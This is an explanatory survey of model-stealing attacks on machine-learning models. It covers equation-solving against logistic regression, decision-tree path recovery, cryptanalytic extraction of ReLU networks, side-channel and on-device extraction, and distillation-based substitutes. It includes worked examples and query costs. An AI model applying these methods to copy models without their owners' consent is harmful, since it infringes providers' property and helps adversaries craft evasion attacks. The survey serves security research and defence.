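# Model stealing attacks on machine learning models, including federated learning and large language models

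## What model stealing is and how success is measured

Model stealing, which many papers call model extraction, means copying all or part of a machine learning model without the owner's permission. The typical attacker can't see inside the model. They send it inputs, collect its outputs, and use these to recover the model's parameters or build a second model that behaves like the first.

A model here is a function f that takes an input x (such as a photograph, a row of medical measurements or a piece of text) and returns an output f(x). Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the output for each input. In a neural network, most parameters are called weights. Before training, the developer chooses the hyperparameters, such as how fast the model learns or how heavily training penalises large weights. These choices usually include the architecture, meaning the number,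 type and arrangement of a network's layers. A prediction service keeps the model on the provider's computers and lets customers send inputs through a programming interface (an API), often for a fee. A query is one input and the output returned for it.

The model under attack is the target model and the attacker's copy is the substitute model, although terminology varies between papers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, reports that the copy is also called a "knockoff", "copycat", "clone" or "student".

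Research on model stealing began with spam filters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who can send test messages to a filter and learns only whether each one is classified as spam. The spammer wants to get a message through with the least damage to its sales pitch. Lowd and Meek explicitly did not aim for a perfect model of the filter, but for filters that add up weighted, continuous features, their algorithm also estimates the weights to any precision the attacker chooses. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied commercial prediction services. They attacked models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, and obtained copies that matched the originals on every input tested, in some cases by solving equations for the exact parameters.

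### Why anyone steals a model

The most obvious motive for stealing a model is to avoid paying to use it. Tramèr and colleagues report that in 2016 Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions for models that customers rented out to each other. Someone with a working copy no longer pays such fees. The provider can also lose money on training, because some services charge little to train a model and expect to recover the cost from later predictions, which they can't do if the customer copies the model and leaves.

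Other attackers want a copy to practice on. They can run it on their own machine and take their time finding inputs that fool it, without being watched, then try those inputs on the original. This matters most when the target is meant to detect abuse, as spam filters, malware scanners and fraud detectors are.

A copy can also reveal training data. Model inversion reconstructs a typical training input, such as a face, by searching for the input that a model assigns to a given class with the most confidence. An attacker who ran it directly against a remote face-recognition model would need about 20,600 queries per person, or about 800,000 for all 40 people in the data that Tramèr and colleagues used. They instead stole the model with 41,216 queries and ran the inversion on their copy. The reconstructed faces looked the same as those from the original model. Stealing the model takes the same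 number of queries however many faces the attacker wants, so it reduces the total for three or more faces.

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes theft-motivated attackers, who want a free replacement for the target model, from reconnaissance-motivated attackers, who study the copy in order to attack the original. The motive affects how success should be measured, because a copy that corrects the target's mistakes is acceptable for theft but not for reconnaissance.

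### What the attacker knows, sees and can afford

A threat model is the set of assumptions a security analysis makes about the attacker. For model stealing, these assumptions cover what the attacker already knows, what form the target's answers take, and how many queries the attacker can make.

Researchers usually assume black-box access, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. White-box access means the attacker already knows the architecture and parameters, and grey-box access covers everything in between. In practice, a pure black box is rare. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, assume the attacker normally understands the task about as well as the designer did. They also point out that many image and language models start from a public pretrained model, which tells the attacker a good deal about the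 model behind the API.

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a model on their own data and send model updates, not the data, to a server, which combines them into one global model. The server commonly sends the global model back to the clients for the next round, so a dishonest client may have the model's parameters without ever querying it.

The second part is what comes back. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels for a classifier, from least to most revealing:

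- the label of the most likely class, and nothing more (label-only access)
- that label with a confidence score
- the k most likely classes with their scores
- the scores of all classes
- the logits, which are the raw numbers from which the model computes its scores.

The step from logits to scores is the softmax function. If the logits are z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

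Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an attacker who sees the probabilities can recover the logits only up to that constant. A label alone gives the attacker far less information, because it shows which side of a boundary an input lies on but not how far away the boundary is.

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Customers mostly see the finished text. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that some APIs also return log probabilities, and some let the customer adjust the randomness of the choice or add a bias to chosen tokens (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). These features give an attacker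 much more to measure.

The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker can send before running out of money, reaching the provider's rate limit or being noticed. At the 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, $100 bought 200,000. Limits can also slow an attack. In an example from Oliynyk and colleagues, an attack that needs 3,000 queries takes three days against an API that allows 1,000 free queries a day. Raw query counts are misleading when targets differ in size, since a bigger model generally takes more queries to copy, so they recommend dividing the count by the number of parameters in the target.

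### What there is to copy

Oliynyk and colleagues classify the attacks by whether the attacker obtains a training hyperparameter, the architecture, the learned parameters or the model's behaviour. The first three are exact properties, so the attacker either has the right value (or something very near it) or does not, whereas a copy can match the model's behaviour to varying degrees.

The goals partly depend on one another. Most methods for solving for parameters require knowing the architecture, so attackers often steal it first. Hyperparameters can stay secret even when everything else about the model is known. The survey describes an attack by Wang and Gong in which an attacker who already has a model's parameters uses them to recover how heavily training penalised large weights.

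Jagielski and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify a neural network's exact parameters from inputs and outputs alone, because different parameters can produce identical behavior. For example, in a network that uses ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling all the weights and the bias going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the output unchanged on every input. Reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves it unchanged. Recovering a neural network's weights from queries can therefore mean, at best, finding one member of a large family of networks that all behave identically.

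Attackers who want to copy a model's behaviour mostly use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation is a standard, legitimate technique that developers often use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It becomes model stealing only when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

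Below, f is the target, g is the substitute, and top(·) is the class with the highest score. Jagielski and colleagues separate three standards for how good a copy is, listed from easiest to hardest.

Accuracy(g) = Pr[ top(g(x)) = y ], where x is an input from the task's own data and y is its true label.

Fidelity(g, f) = Pr[ top(g(x)) = top(f(x)) ], where x comes from whatever range of inputs the attacker cares about.

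Functional equivalence: g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x.

Accuracy is the share of inputs the copy gets right, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target. Copies with the same accuracy can differ in fidelity. Suppose a target sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes and gets 8 out of 10 right. A copy that gets the same 8 right and repeats both of the target's errors has 80% accuracy and 100% fidelity. If it gives different wrong answers on those two photographs, its accuracy is still 80%, but its fidelity is also 80%. A copy that gets 8 right but gets two wrong that the target got right agrees with the target on only 6, so it has 80% accuracy and 60% fidelity. A copy that gets all 10 right has 100% accuracy but only 80% fidelity, because it doesn't repeat the target's two errors.

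An attacker who wants a model to use would choose the copy with ten right answers, while one who plans to attack the original would choose the copy that repeats the target's two errors, since the attack can exploit them.

In older papers, "accuracy" can mean fidelity. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, use "extraction accuracy" for a copy's agreement with the target. They recognized the distinction, noting in a footnote that a copy can predict true labels better than the target does and still match it poorly. The three-way split has since become common; *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), for instance, uses it unchanged.

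A fidelity figure also means little unless the test inputs are specified. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, under the unusually favourable assumption that the attacker has the owner's exact training set and setup. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, but on only 67.1% of pictures altered to fool the target and 60.2% of random noise inputs. Matching the owner's random starting weights and order of training data raised these figures only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%. The remaining differences came from tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic. A copy can therefore match the target closely on normal data and still be a poor guide to its behaviour on the inputs that matter to an attacker scouting for weaknesses.

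For that reason, some papers also report transferability, which is the share of inputs fooling the substitute that also fool the target. Measuring fidelity doesn't require true labels, so an attacker can do it on any inputs by querying the target.

Functional equivalence is much harder to establish, because nobody can try every input. Tramèr and colleagues checked their copies on held-out data and on about 10,000 random inputs. If a copy agrees on all 10,000, its true rate of disagreement on such inputs is very probably below 0.03%, but this does not prove equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues show that the remaining differences can be very hard to find. They construct networks with a single hidden layer of 3k neurons whose output is nonzero only on a tiny part of the input space. Finding that part takes on the order of pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values each input feature can take.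 For 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so if k = 10, which gives a network of 30 neurons, the attacker needs about 10²⁴ queries.

They also prove that testing whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Vassilev and colleagues overstate this result as a proof that extracting an equivalent model is NP-hard. The theorem covers only the worst case of checking equivalence, and the paper that proves it also reports extracting working equivalents of ordinary two-layer networks.

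These measures fit classifiers best. Two language models can phrase the same answer differently, so counting identical outputs can miss most of the resemblance. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity generally enough to allow any measure of similarity, including matching labels. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, define it as how closely the substitute matches the target. This flexibility makes fidelity figures from different language-model papers hard to compare.

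### Neighbouring attacks

Model stealing is one of several attacks on machine learning systems, and these attacks differ mainly in when they happen and what the attacker wants.

| Attack | Stage | Aim | Type of harm in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | After deployment | Obtain the model's parameters, architecture or behaviour | Privacy |
| Evasion | After deployment | Get a wrong answer by altering an input | Integrity |
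| Data poisoning | Training | Make the trained model fail, generally or on chosen inputs | Availability or integrity |
| Membership inference | After deployment | Find out whether a given record was in the training data | Privacy |
| Training-data extraction | After deployment | Get a generative model to reproduce its training data | Privacy |

Vassilev and colleagues explain that machine learning researchers have come to use "privacy" for secrets about a model as well as secrets about people, so the term covers model theft, whereas traditional computer security would say "confidentiality". Their index lists model extraction under predictive AI, the systems that classify or forecast. It has no separate entry under generative AI, though they say the attack applies there too.

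An attacker who breaks into the provider's network and downloads the weights file also gets the model, as an exact copy. The specialist literature leaves this kind of theft to ordinary cybersecurity. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), excludes such break-ins because the intruder neither interferes with the model's training or operation nor manipulates its inputs and outputs. The two kinds of theft also need different defences, because encryption and access controls protect the file but do little to stop a paying customer from copying the model through many queries.

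Sources differ on whether side-channel attacks count as model stealing. In these attacks, the attacker recovers the model from physical traces of its computation, such as a chip's power use or memory access patterns. AISI Japan lists them as a separate type of attack, while Vassilev et al. and Oliynyk et al. treat them as a way of stealing models.

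## Recovering exact parameters

An attacker who knows the formula behind a model can treat each of the model's answers as an equation whose unknowns are the parameters. For simple models, a few dozen queries give enough equations to solve for the parameters. Neural networks need far more queries, and full extractions have so far succeeded only on small ones.

### Solving equations

Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, is the easiest target. The model multiplies each of its d input features by a weight, adds a constant called the bias (β), and turns the total into a probability:

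p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β))).

Rearranging this gives

ln( p(x) / (1 − p(x)) ) = w·x + β.

The left side is the log-odds, which the attacker can calculate from the returned probability. The right side is linear in the d weights and the bias, so d + 1 queries are enough to find all of them, as long as none of the resulting equations follows from the others.

If a model with two features returns 0.5 for the input (0, 0), 0.8808 for (1, 0) and 0.2689 for (0, 1), the log-odds are 0, 2 and −1. The first answer gives β = 0, the second gives w₁ = 2 and the third gives w₂ = −1. The attacker can then predict that the model will return 0.7311 for (1, 1), and might use a fourth query to check.

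Tramèr and colleagues recovered the parameters of logistic regression models that they had trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than 10⁻⁹. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data.

With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and the softmax function combines them, so the attacker can't calculate the weights directly with a formula. Instead, the attacker searches numerically for the weights that best reproduce the returned probabilities. For a five-class model with 530 unknowns, this attack used 530 queries and took about three seconds on a laptop to produce a copy that matched the original on every input tested. With half as many queries, the copy still had 99.96% agreement with the original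 on test data.

The same search works less well on neural networks, because it can find weights that fit the answers but differ from the original model's. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and 2,225 unknowns. The copy agreed with the original on 98.68% of test data with one query per unknown, and on 99.96% with five.

Commercial services often transformed inputs before the model received them, which complicated the attack. Amazon, for example, sorted numerical features into bins by default. Tramèr and colleagues located the edges of the bins by varying one feature at a time until the model's output jumped, then solved the equations as before. Copying a model that predicts income from census data took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost 15 cents.

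Kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model, includes some of its training examples among its parameters, so solving for the parameters directly reveals private data. Tramèr and colleagues built one that contained 20 images of handwritten digits, and they recovered recognisable copies of the images by solving for its parameters.

If the service returns only labels, the attacker can't calculate log-odds but can still search for points where the label flips. At those points w·x + β = 0, which is again a linear equation. This method, from Lowd and Meek, took about 2,050 queries on average on the same logistic regression models, 50 times as many as with probabilities. It also recovers the weights and bias only up to a common positive factor, since doubling them all leaves every label unchanged.

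### Finding the paths in a decision tree

A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests, such as whether a size is above 40, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. A small change to the input usually has no effect but occasionally moves the input to another leaf, so the tree has no smooth formula for an attacker to invert.

Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence score to tell a decision tree's leaves apart. Two inputs that get the same label and exactly the same confidence have probably landed in the same leaf. In one of their examples, the attacker starts with an item of size 50 and colour red. A binary search over sizes from 0 to 100 shows that the answer changes at 40 and 60, so this leaf requires a size between 40 and 60. Trying the other colours shows whether the leaf also requires red. Each change of answer leads to a new leaf, and the attacker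 repeats the procedure from there until no unexplored leaves remain.

The prediction service BigML made decision trees easier to extract by accepting inputs with missing features. When a tree tested a feature that the input lacked, the service returned the values stored at that node. An attacker could therefore start with an empty input, add one feature at a time to find which one the first test uses, and work down the tree in the same way.

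For a BigML tree with 26 leaves, trained on German credit data, the leaf-by-leaf method took 1,722 queries and the top-down method took 1,150. Both recovered every path exactly. The top-down attack lasted 631 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the service to reply.

Decision trees are harder to copy when several leaves share the same confidence score. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and confidence. The leaf-by-leaf method missed so many leaves that its copy agreed with the original on only 86.4% of random inputs. A top-down method used 4,013 queries and produced a copy that agreed on all of the random inputs. Even with the top-down method, the largest tree tested, which had 318 leaves, took 29,609 queries.

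### Taking a ReLU network apart

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) showed how to recover a neural network's weights almost exactly, one neuron at a time. They compare the task to breaking a cipher by encrypting messages of the attacker's choice, with the weights as the secret key. Cryptographers spent decades learning to build ciphers that withstand such attacks, while neural network designers mostly aim for accuracy.

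Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, then applies an activation function. A ReLU neuron is "on" when this sum is positive and "off" when ReLU replaces it with zero. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, the network is a linear function of its input. Its slopes change only at critical points, which are inputs where some neuron's sum is zero.

To find a critical point, the attacker picks a random line through the space of inputs and estimates the slope at both ends by making tiny changes to the input. If the slopes differ, a neuron switches somewhere in between, and the attacker locates the switch by repeatedly halving the interval.

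Suppose the network is the single neuron f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1). The point (1, 1) is critical because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. On the side where the neuron is on, the slopes are 6 in the x₁ direction and −3 in the x₂ direction. On the other side, both are zero. The difference is (6, −3), or 3 × (2, −1), so the attacker learns that the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The bias follows because the neuron's input to the ReLU is zero at (1, 1). In a larger network, the other neurons also contribute to the slopes, but equally on both sides, so their contributions cancel in the subtraction.

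The attacker never learns the factor of 3 separately but doesn't need to, because any positive scale gives an equivalent network. The attacker does need the sign, and the bend alone doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. For any number z, ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), so a neuron and its mirror image produce the same bend and differ only by a straight-line term.

When a layer has no more neurons than inputs, the attacker can usually check the guessed signs of a neuron's weights directly. They use those signs to find one input that slightly raises the neuron's calculated sum and another that lowers it, without changing the other sums in the layer. If the output changes only when the calculated sum goes down, the guess was backwards and the attacker flips the signs.

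The attacker first has to separate the first layer's critical points from those of deeper layers, since a random line crosses both. Carlini and colleagues run the first-layer calculation on all of them. Two points from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights up to scale, while points from deeper neurons give results that don't match each other. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate its outputs and treat the rest as a smaller network.

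Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker no longer controls their inputs. At any point, about half of the neurons in the previous layer are off, and a weight attached to an off neuron has no measurable effect. Each critical point therefore gives only some of a neuron's weights, and the attacker has to combine several points. If one point gives (2, ?, 4) and another gives (1, 5, ?), the first entries show that the scales differ by a factor of two, so the combined result is (2, 10, 4). In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), the attacker repeatedly collects more critical points and regroups them for neurons whose weights are still incomplete.

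Small errors also grow from layer to layer. In the basic version of the attack, first-layer weights are off by about 10⁻⁶ and second-layer weights by about 10⁻⁴, which can make the third layer unrecoverable. Carlini and colleagues added a refinement step that doubles the number of correct binary digits in the layers found so far.

The table compares their attack with two earlier ones. A network labelled 784-128-1 has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output.

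| Network | Parameters | Attack | Queries | Largest error in the copy's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 34 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Carlini and colleagues | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | 4.2 million | 0.09 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Carlini and colleagues | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Carlini and colleagues | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
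| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The 100,480-parameter network recognises handwritten digits, and copying it took less than an hour. The paper's headline claim of 100 times fewer queries than earlier work holds for its networks with more than one hidden layer, which are all tiny. On the larger, single-layer network, the attack was more precise than its predecessor but used about two and a half times as many queries.

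### From guessing signs to reading labels

Carlini and colleagues could find signs efficiently only in networks that narrow from layer to layer. In other networks, they had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) avoids this search with a technique called the neuron wiggle.

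The attacker starts at a critical point of the neuron and looks for a small change to the input that moves this neuron's sum a lot and the other neurons' sums much less. They apply the change forwards and then backwards. In one direction the neuron is on and passes the change towards the output, and in the other it is off and blocks it. The direction with the larger effect on the output is probably the "on" side. The effects of other neurons can make the result wrong at any one point, so the attacker has to repeat the test at many points, and 200 per neuron were enough. The first and last hidden layers needed different methods.

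They attacked a network for CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The network had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. They found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. That time covers only the recovery of the signs. A full extraction also needs every neuron's weights up to scale, for which the paper relies on the 2020 method.

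All of this assumes that the attacker sees numerical outputs. An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure the slopes directly, but can still find points on the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces that meet at an angle where a neuron switches on or off, so the angles contain some of the same information as the slopes.

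Chen, Dong and colleagues claimed the first functionally equivalent extraction from labels in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024). They tested networks of up to 100,000 parameters, and extraction took at most several hours on a single processor core. In 2025, Carlini, Shamir and three co-authors presented an attack that they describe as polynomial-time, meaning that its running time shouldn't grow exponentially with network size. Ito, Miura and Todo dispute that description in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025).

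Later experiments suggest that label-only attacks are still far from working on real targets. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete extraction of trained networks with four and six hidden layers, each only 16 neurons wide. The attack found every neuron except those that are never or almost never active, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of random inputs. Even at this size, collecting enough points on the decision boundary takes many queries. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves the sign-finding step, and its experiments use images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, which reduces a CIFAR10 image from 3,072 input values to 192.

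*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result for attackers. The attack could use the target's gradients, internal activations and even parameters, none of which a real attacker would have. Across eight runs on the largest network tested, it still recovered no ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer. With Leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of a negative sum instead of zero, it recovered between 51 and 57. One likely reason is that a Leaky ReLU neuron still responds when its sum is negative, so its connections always have some effect to measure.

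### What stops the method on large models

Numerical precision is probably the most serious obstacle. The attack estimates slopes by changing the input very slightly and subtracting two nearly equal outputs. A change of 10⁻⁶ is easy to detect with 64-bit numbers, where values near 1 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, but it is usually rounded away with 16-bit numbers, where they are about 0.001 apart. Rounding inside the network also creates small steps in the output, which can look like neurons switching.

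*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives this as one reason why the known attacks don't apply to its own targets, which are fairly large convolutional networks (the usual design for images) running on 16-bit arithmetic. It also says that the attacks handle only small or simple networks that narrow from layer to layer. This second objection is less convincing, because Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that their method handles many networks that widen and works unchanged on convolutional ones, since a convolution is a special case of an ordinary layer. However, they demonstrated it on a fully connected network in 64-bit arithmetic, and they expect that considerably deeper networks may need even more precision.

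Depth makes the precision problem worse, since the attacker uses the recovered layers to calculate the inputs to the next one. It also makes some neurons harder to reach. If a neuron almost never switches on or off, the attacker may not find a critical point for it within the query budget. A copy without that neuron can be very close to the original, but it won't be exact.

The activation function is a more basic limit. Carlini and colleagues call ReLU the only assumption fundamental to their attack, because a smooth function such as the sigmoid has no critical points to find. The 2025 paper *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* extends the method to a variant whose slope for negative sums is learned in training, but PReLU also has a sharp bend. Fefferman proved in 1994 that the complete input-output behaviour of a sigmoid network determines its architecture and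 weights, apart from trivial rearrangements, so smooth networks aren't safe in principle. Attackers lacked a practical way to use this result, and Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues took up the extraction of networks with non-linear activations at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026.

Two papers from September 2026 also relax the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* does this for networks in general, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* does it for convolutional ones. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses the several numbers that most classifiers return per query, whereas the 2020 attack used only one.

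Nearly all of the assumptions fail for large language models. They have billions of weights and mostly use smooth activation functions. Their input is a sequence of tokens, so a customer can't change it by a millionth. The text they return is usually sampled from the model's probabilities. Estimating a single probability near one half to within 10⁻⁶ by repeating a query would take about 250 billion samples. The exception is the last layer, which is linear and which researchers have partly recovered through commercial APIs. Providers of smaller models can also round their outputs as a defence, although Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja argue that this has drawbacks.

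### Side channels

An attacker near the hardware may be able to extract a model without seeing its outputs, because a chip's timing, power use and electromagnetic signals vary with the operations it performs. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on these attacks.

The architecture is easier to recover than the parameters. On a simple processor, each type of layer leaves a recognisable pattern in a recording of power use, so the attacker can count the layers by eye. A layer's running time indicates roughly how many neurons it has, and timing also distinguishes ReLU from softmax. Graphics processors do many things in parallel, which blurs these patterns, so attackers instead compare the recording with those of well-known designs.

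That works only if the target resembles a known design. For instance, every study in the review that recovered the architecture assumed that the small grids of weights in a convolutional layer are square. Horváth and colleagues recorded a chip running a 1 × 4 grid and a 2 × 2 grid, and the signals were hard to tell apart at first glance, although their timing differed slightly. An attacker who never considers non-square grids would get the architecture wrong, and then probably the weights too.

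To get the weights, attackers use a statistical method from code-breaking called differential power analysis. They know the inputs and test the possible values of one weight at a time. For each value, they calculate the result of the chip's multiplication and predict how much power the chip would draw, for example from the number of 1s in the binary result. The value whose predictions best match the power measurements over many runs is probably the right one. They then move on to the next weight. For nine 8-bit weights, this means testing 9 × 256 = 2,304 values instead of 256⁹ combinations.

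In laboratories this has worked well on simple networks. Researchers have recovered up to 100% of the weights in networks whose weights take only two values. They have also recovered 8-bit weights from programmable chips, and seven or eight bits of 32-bit weights from ordinary processors. The conditions were favourable, however. The typical attacker in these studies

- can place a probe near a chip that has no protection against side channels
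- has an identical device to practise on
- knows the exact inputs and the architecture.

Outside the two-valued networks, the experiments also mostly targeted the first layer, and many recovered only a single 3 × 3 grid of weights, on the assumption that the rest could be recovered the same way. Horváth and colleagues doubt this, because errors in the first layer distort the attacker's calculations for the second, and so on through the network. They simulated the effect by adding noise to the weights of trained image classifiers. For MobileNet, a compact network for phones, the correlation between extracted and true weights has to exceed 99.94% to keep the copy's accuracy above 77.8%, but the best existing attacks reach 99.75%.

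Their figures for DenseNet-121 are less reassuring. It keeps an accuracy above 80% as long as the correlation is at least 99.7%, which an attacker could just reach by maintaining first-layer quality through every layer. Nobody in the review had shown this on a large network. A damaged copy can also be useful, since an attacker with some data of their own could train it further.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* argues that extracting weights by power analysis is harder than people think. The review also found no attacks of this kind on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Hardware makers' move towards 8-bit numbers could help attackers, because it leaves fewer values to test for each weight.

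Zhao and colleagues distinguish software side-channel attacks from hardware ones. In a software attack, which doesn't require a probe, a malicious program observes how another program runs, for instance which parts of a shared memory cache it uses. This mostly reveals the model's architecture, and the attacker first has to get the malicious program onto the same machine.

Side channels can also provide information that a query attack lacks. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Coqueret and colleagues combine label-only queries with electromagnetic signals that reveal whether individual ReLU neurons are on or off. A label-only attacker would otherwise have to infer those states from the shape of the decision boundary. The combined attack also works on some networks that aren't fully connected.

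### Models on phones and other devices

Many apps contain the whole model so that it can run offline and without sending private data to a server. Anyone who downloads such an app has the model file, which is often unprotected.

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, collected about 210,000 Android app packages published from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models in them. They could extract 48.81% of these models in readable form just by unpacking the apps. Many apps use the same model, and among the roughly 3,000 distinct models the share was 33.83%. The success rate rose over the four years of the study, even though protection became more widely available. A later review, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), describes all 16,500 models as successfully extracted, about twice the real number.

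Even with a readable model file, the attacker has to work out what input the model expects and what its output labels mean, which may require studying the app's code. Some developers also compile their models into machine code, which hides the structure. This protection is weaker than it appears, at least for standard designs. The 2026 review describes a tool that converts compiled models back into editable ones and recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy.

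An app must decrypt an encrypted model before using it, and an attacker who controls the phone can then try to copy the model from memory. Earlier researchers had done this with a model under three layers of encryption. When Nayan and colleagues tried a published tool on ten encrypted models from real apps, they recovered no complete and useful models. Some apps blocked the tool, and others would run the model only for users with a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country.

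Nayan and colleagues also had no success with published side-channel tools. One tool reproduced its published results but failed on models from real apps because the log files were incompatible. Another supported only four outdated hardware architectures, so they couldn't run it on their models. They also point out that side-channel attackers are easier to notice because they must share memory or a machine with the target and record large amounts of data.

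## Training a substitute on the target's answers

The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues found that the vast majority of published attacks use distillation, in which the attacker trains a model on the target's answers instead of solving for the target's parameters. The target doesn't need to have ReLU neurons or give very precise outputs. Distillation can work on any model whose behaviour another model can learn, but the attacker has to give up on an exact copy.

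### The training loop

The general procedure has five steps:

1. Collect or create a first set of inputs.
2. Send them to the target and record its answers.
3. Train the substitute to give the same answers.
4. Choose new inputs, often with the help of the substitute.
5. Go back to step 2 until the query budget runs out or the substitute stops improving.

Some attackers choose all their inputs in advance and go through the loop only once.

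Training adjusts the substitute's parameters to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how far its outputs are from the target's. Let f_k(x) be the probability that the target gives to class k, and g_k(x) the substitute's probability for the same class. If the target returns all its probabilities, the usual loss over n queries is the cross-entropy:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ f_k(xᵢ) · ln g_k(xᵢ).

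With label-only access, the attacker knows only the target's chosen class for each input, cᵢ, and the loss becomes

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln g_cᵢ(xᵢ).

Suppose the target assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for fox and 0.1 for dog. The first loss is lowest when the substitute returns the same three probabilities. The label-only loss keeps falling as the substitute's probability for cat approaches 1. A substitute trained with the label-only loss therefore learns that the photograph shows a cat, but not that the target assigned fox half the probability of cat.

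*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers. In every paper that compared the two kinds of answer, probabilities produced better copies.

The attacks differ most in how they choose inputs, which depends largely on what data the attacker has.

### Synthetic points around a few examples

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues wanted a copy of the target only to practise fooling it. The target was a handwritten-digit classifier that an online service, MetaMind, had trained automatically on data the researchers uploaded. It was 94.97% accurate and returned only labels.

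In one version of the attack, they drew the starting inputs themselves with a laptop trackpad, ten of each digit. They had already tried random noise, but the copies learned nothing from it, probably because noise looks nothing like digits. They then made each new input from an old one:

x_new = x + λ · sgn( ∂g_c(x)/∂x ).

Here c is the label the target gave to x, and λ is the step size, set to 0.1. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each derivative. The derivatives come from the copy, so calculating them requires no queries to the target. For example, an image might have two pixels, with brightness 0.4 and 0.7. If brightening the first pixel raises the copy's score for c and brightening the second lowers it, the new input is (0.5, 0.6). The attacker gets the target's labels for the new inputs, retrains the copy and repeats. Each round doubles the set, so 100 drawings become 6,400 inputs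 after six rounds.

The aim is to learn where the target's decision boundaries lie by sampling the directions in which the output changes. With a positive λ, however, each step raises the copy's score for the current label, which usually moves the input away from the boundary. A negative λ moves it closer. Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign every few rounds gave a better copy. They suggested that switching also helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels beyond their permitted range.

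The copy that started from the trackpad drawings was only 67.00% accurate, but 78.72% of the altered digits made with it fooled the target. Starting from 150 real test images raised the two figures to 81.20% and 84.24%. A copy's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how often its altered images will fool the target. In a similar experiment on traffic signs, a copy with 60.12% accuracy was about as useful for fooling the target as copies with 71.42% accuracy, or more useful.

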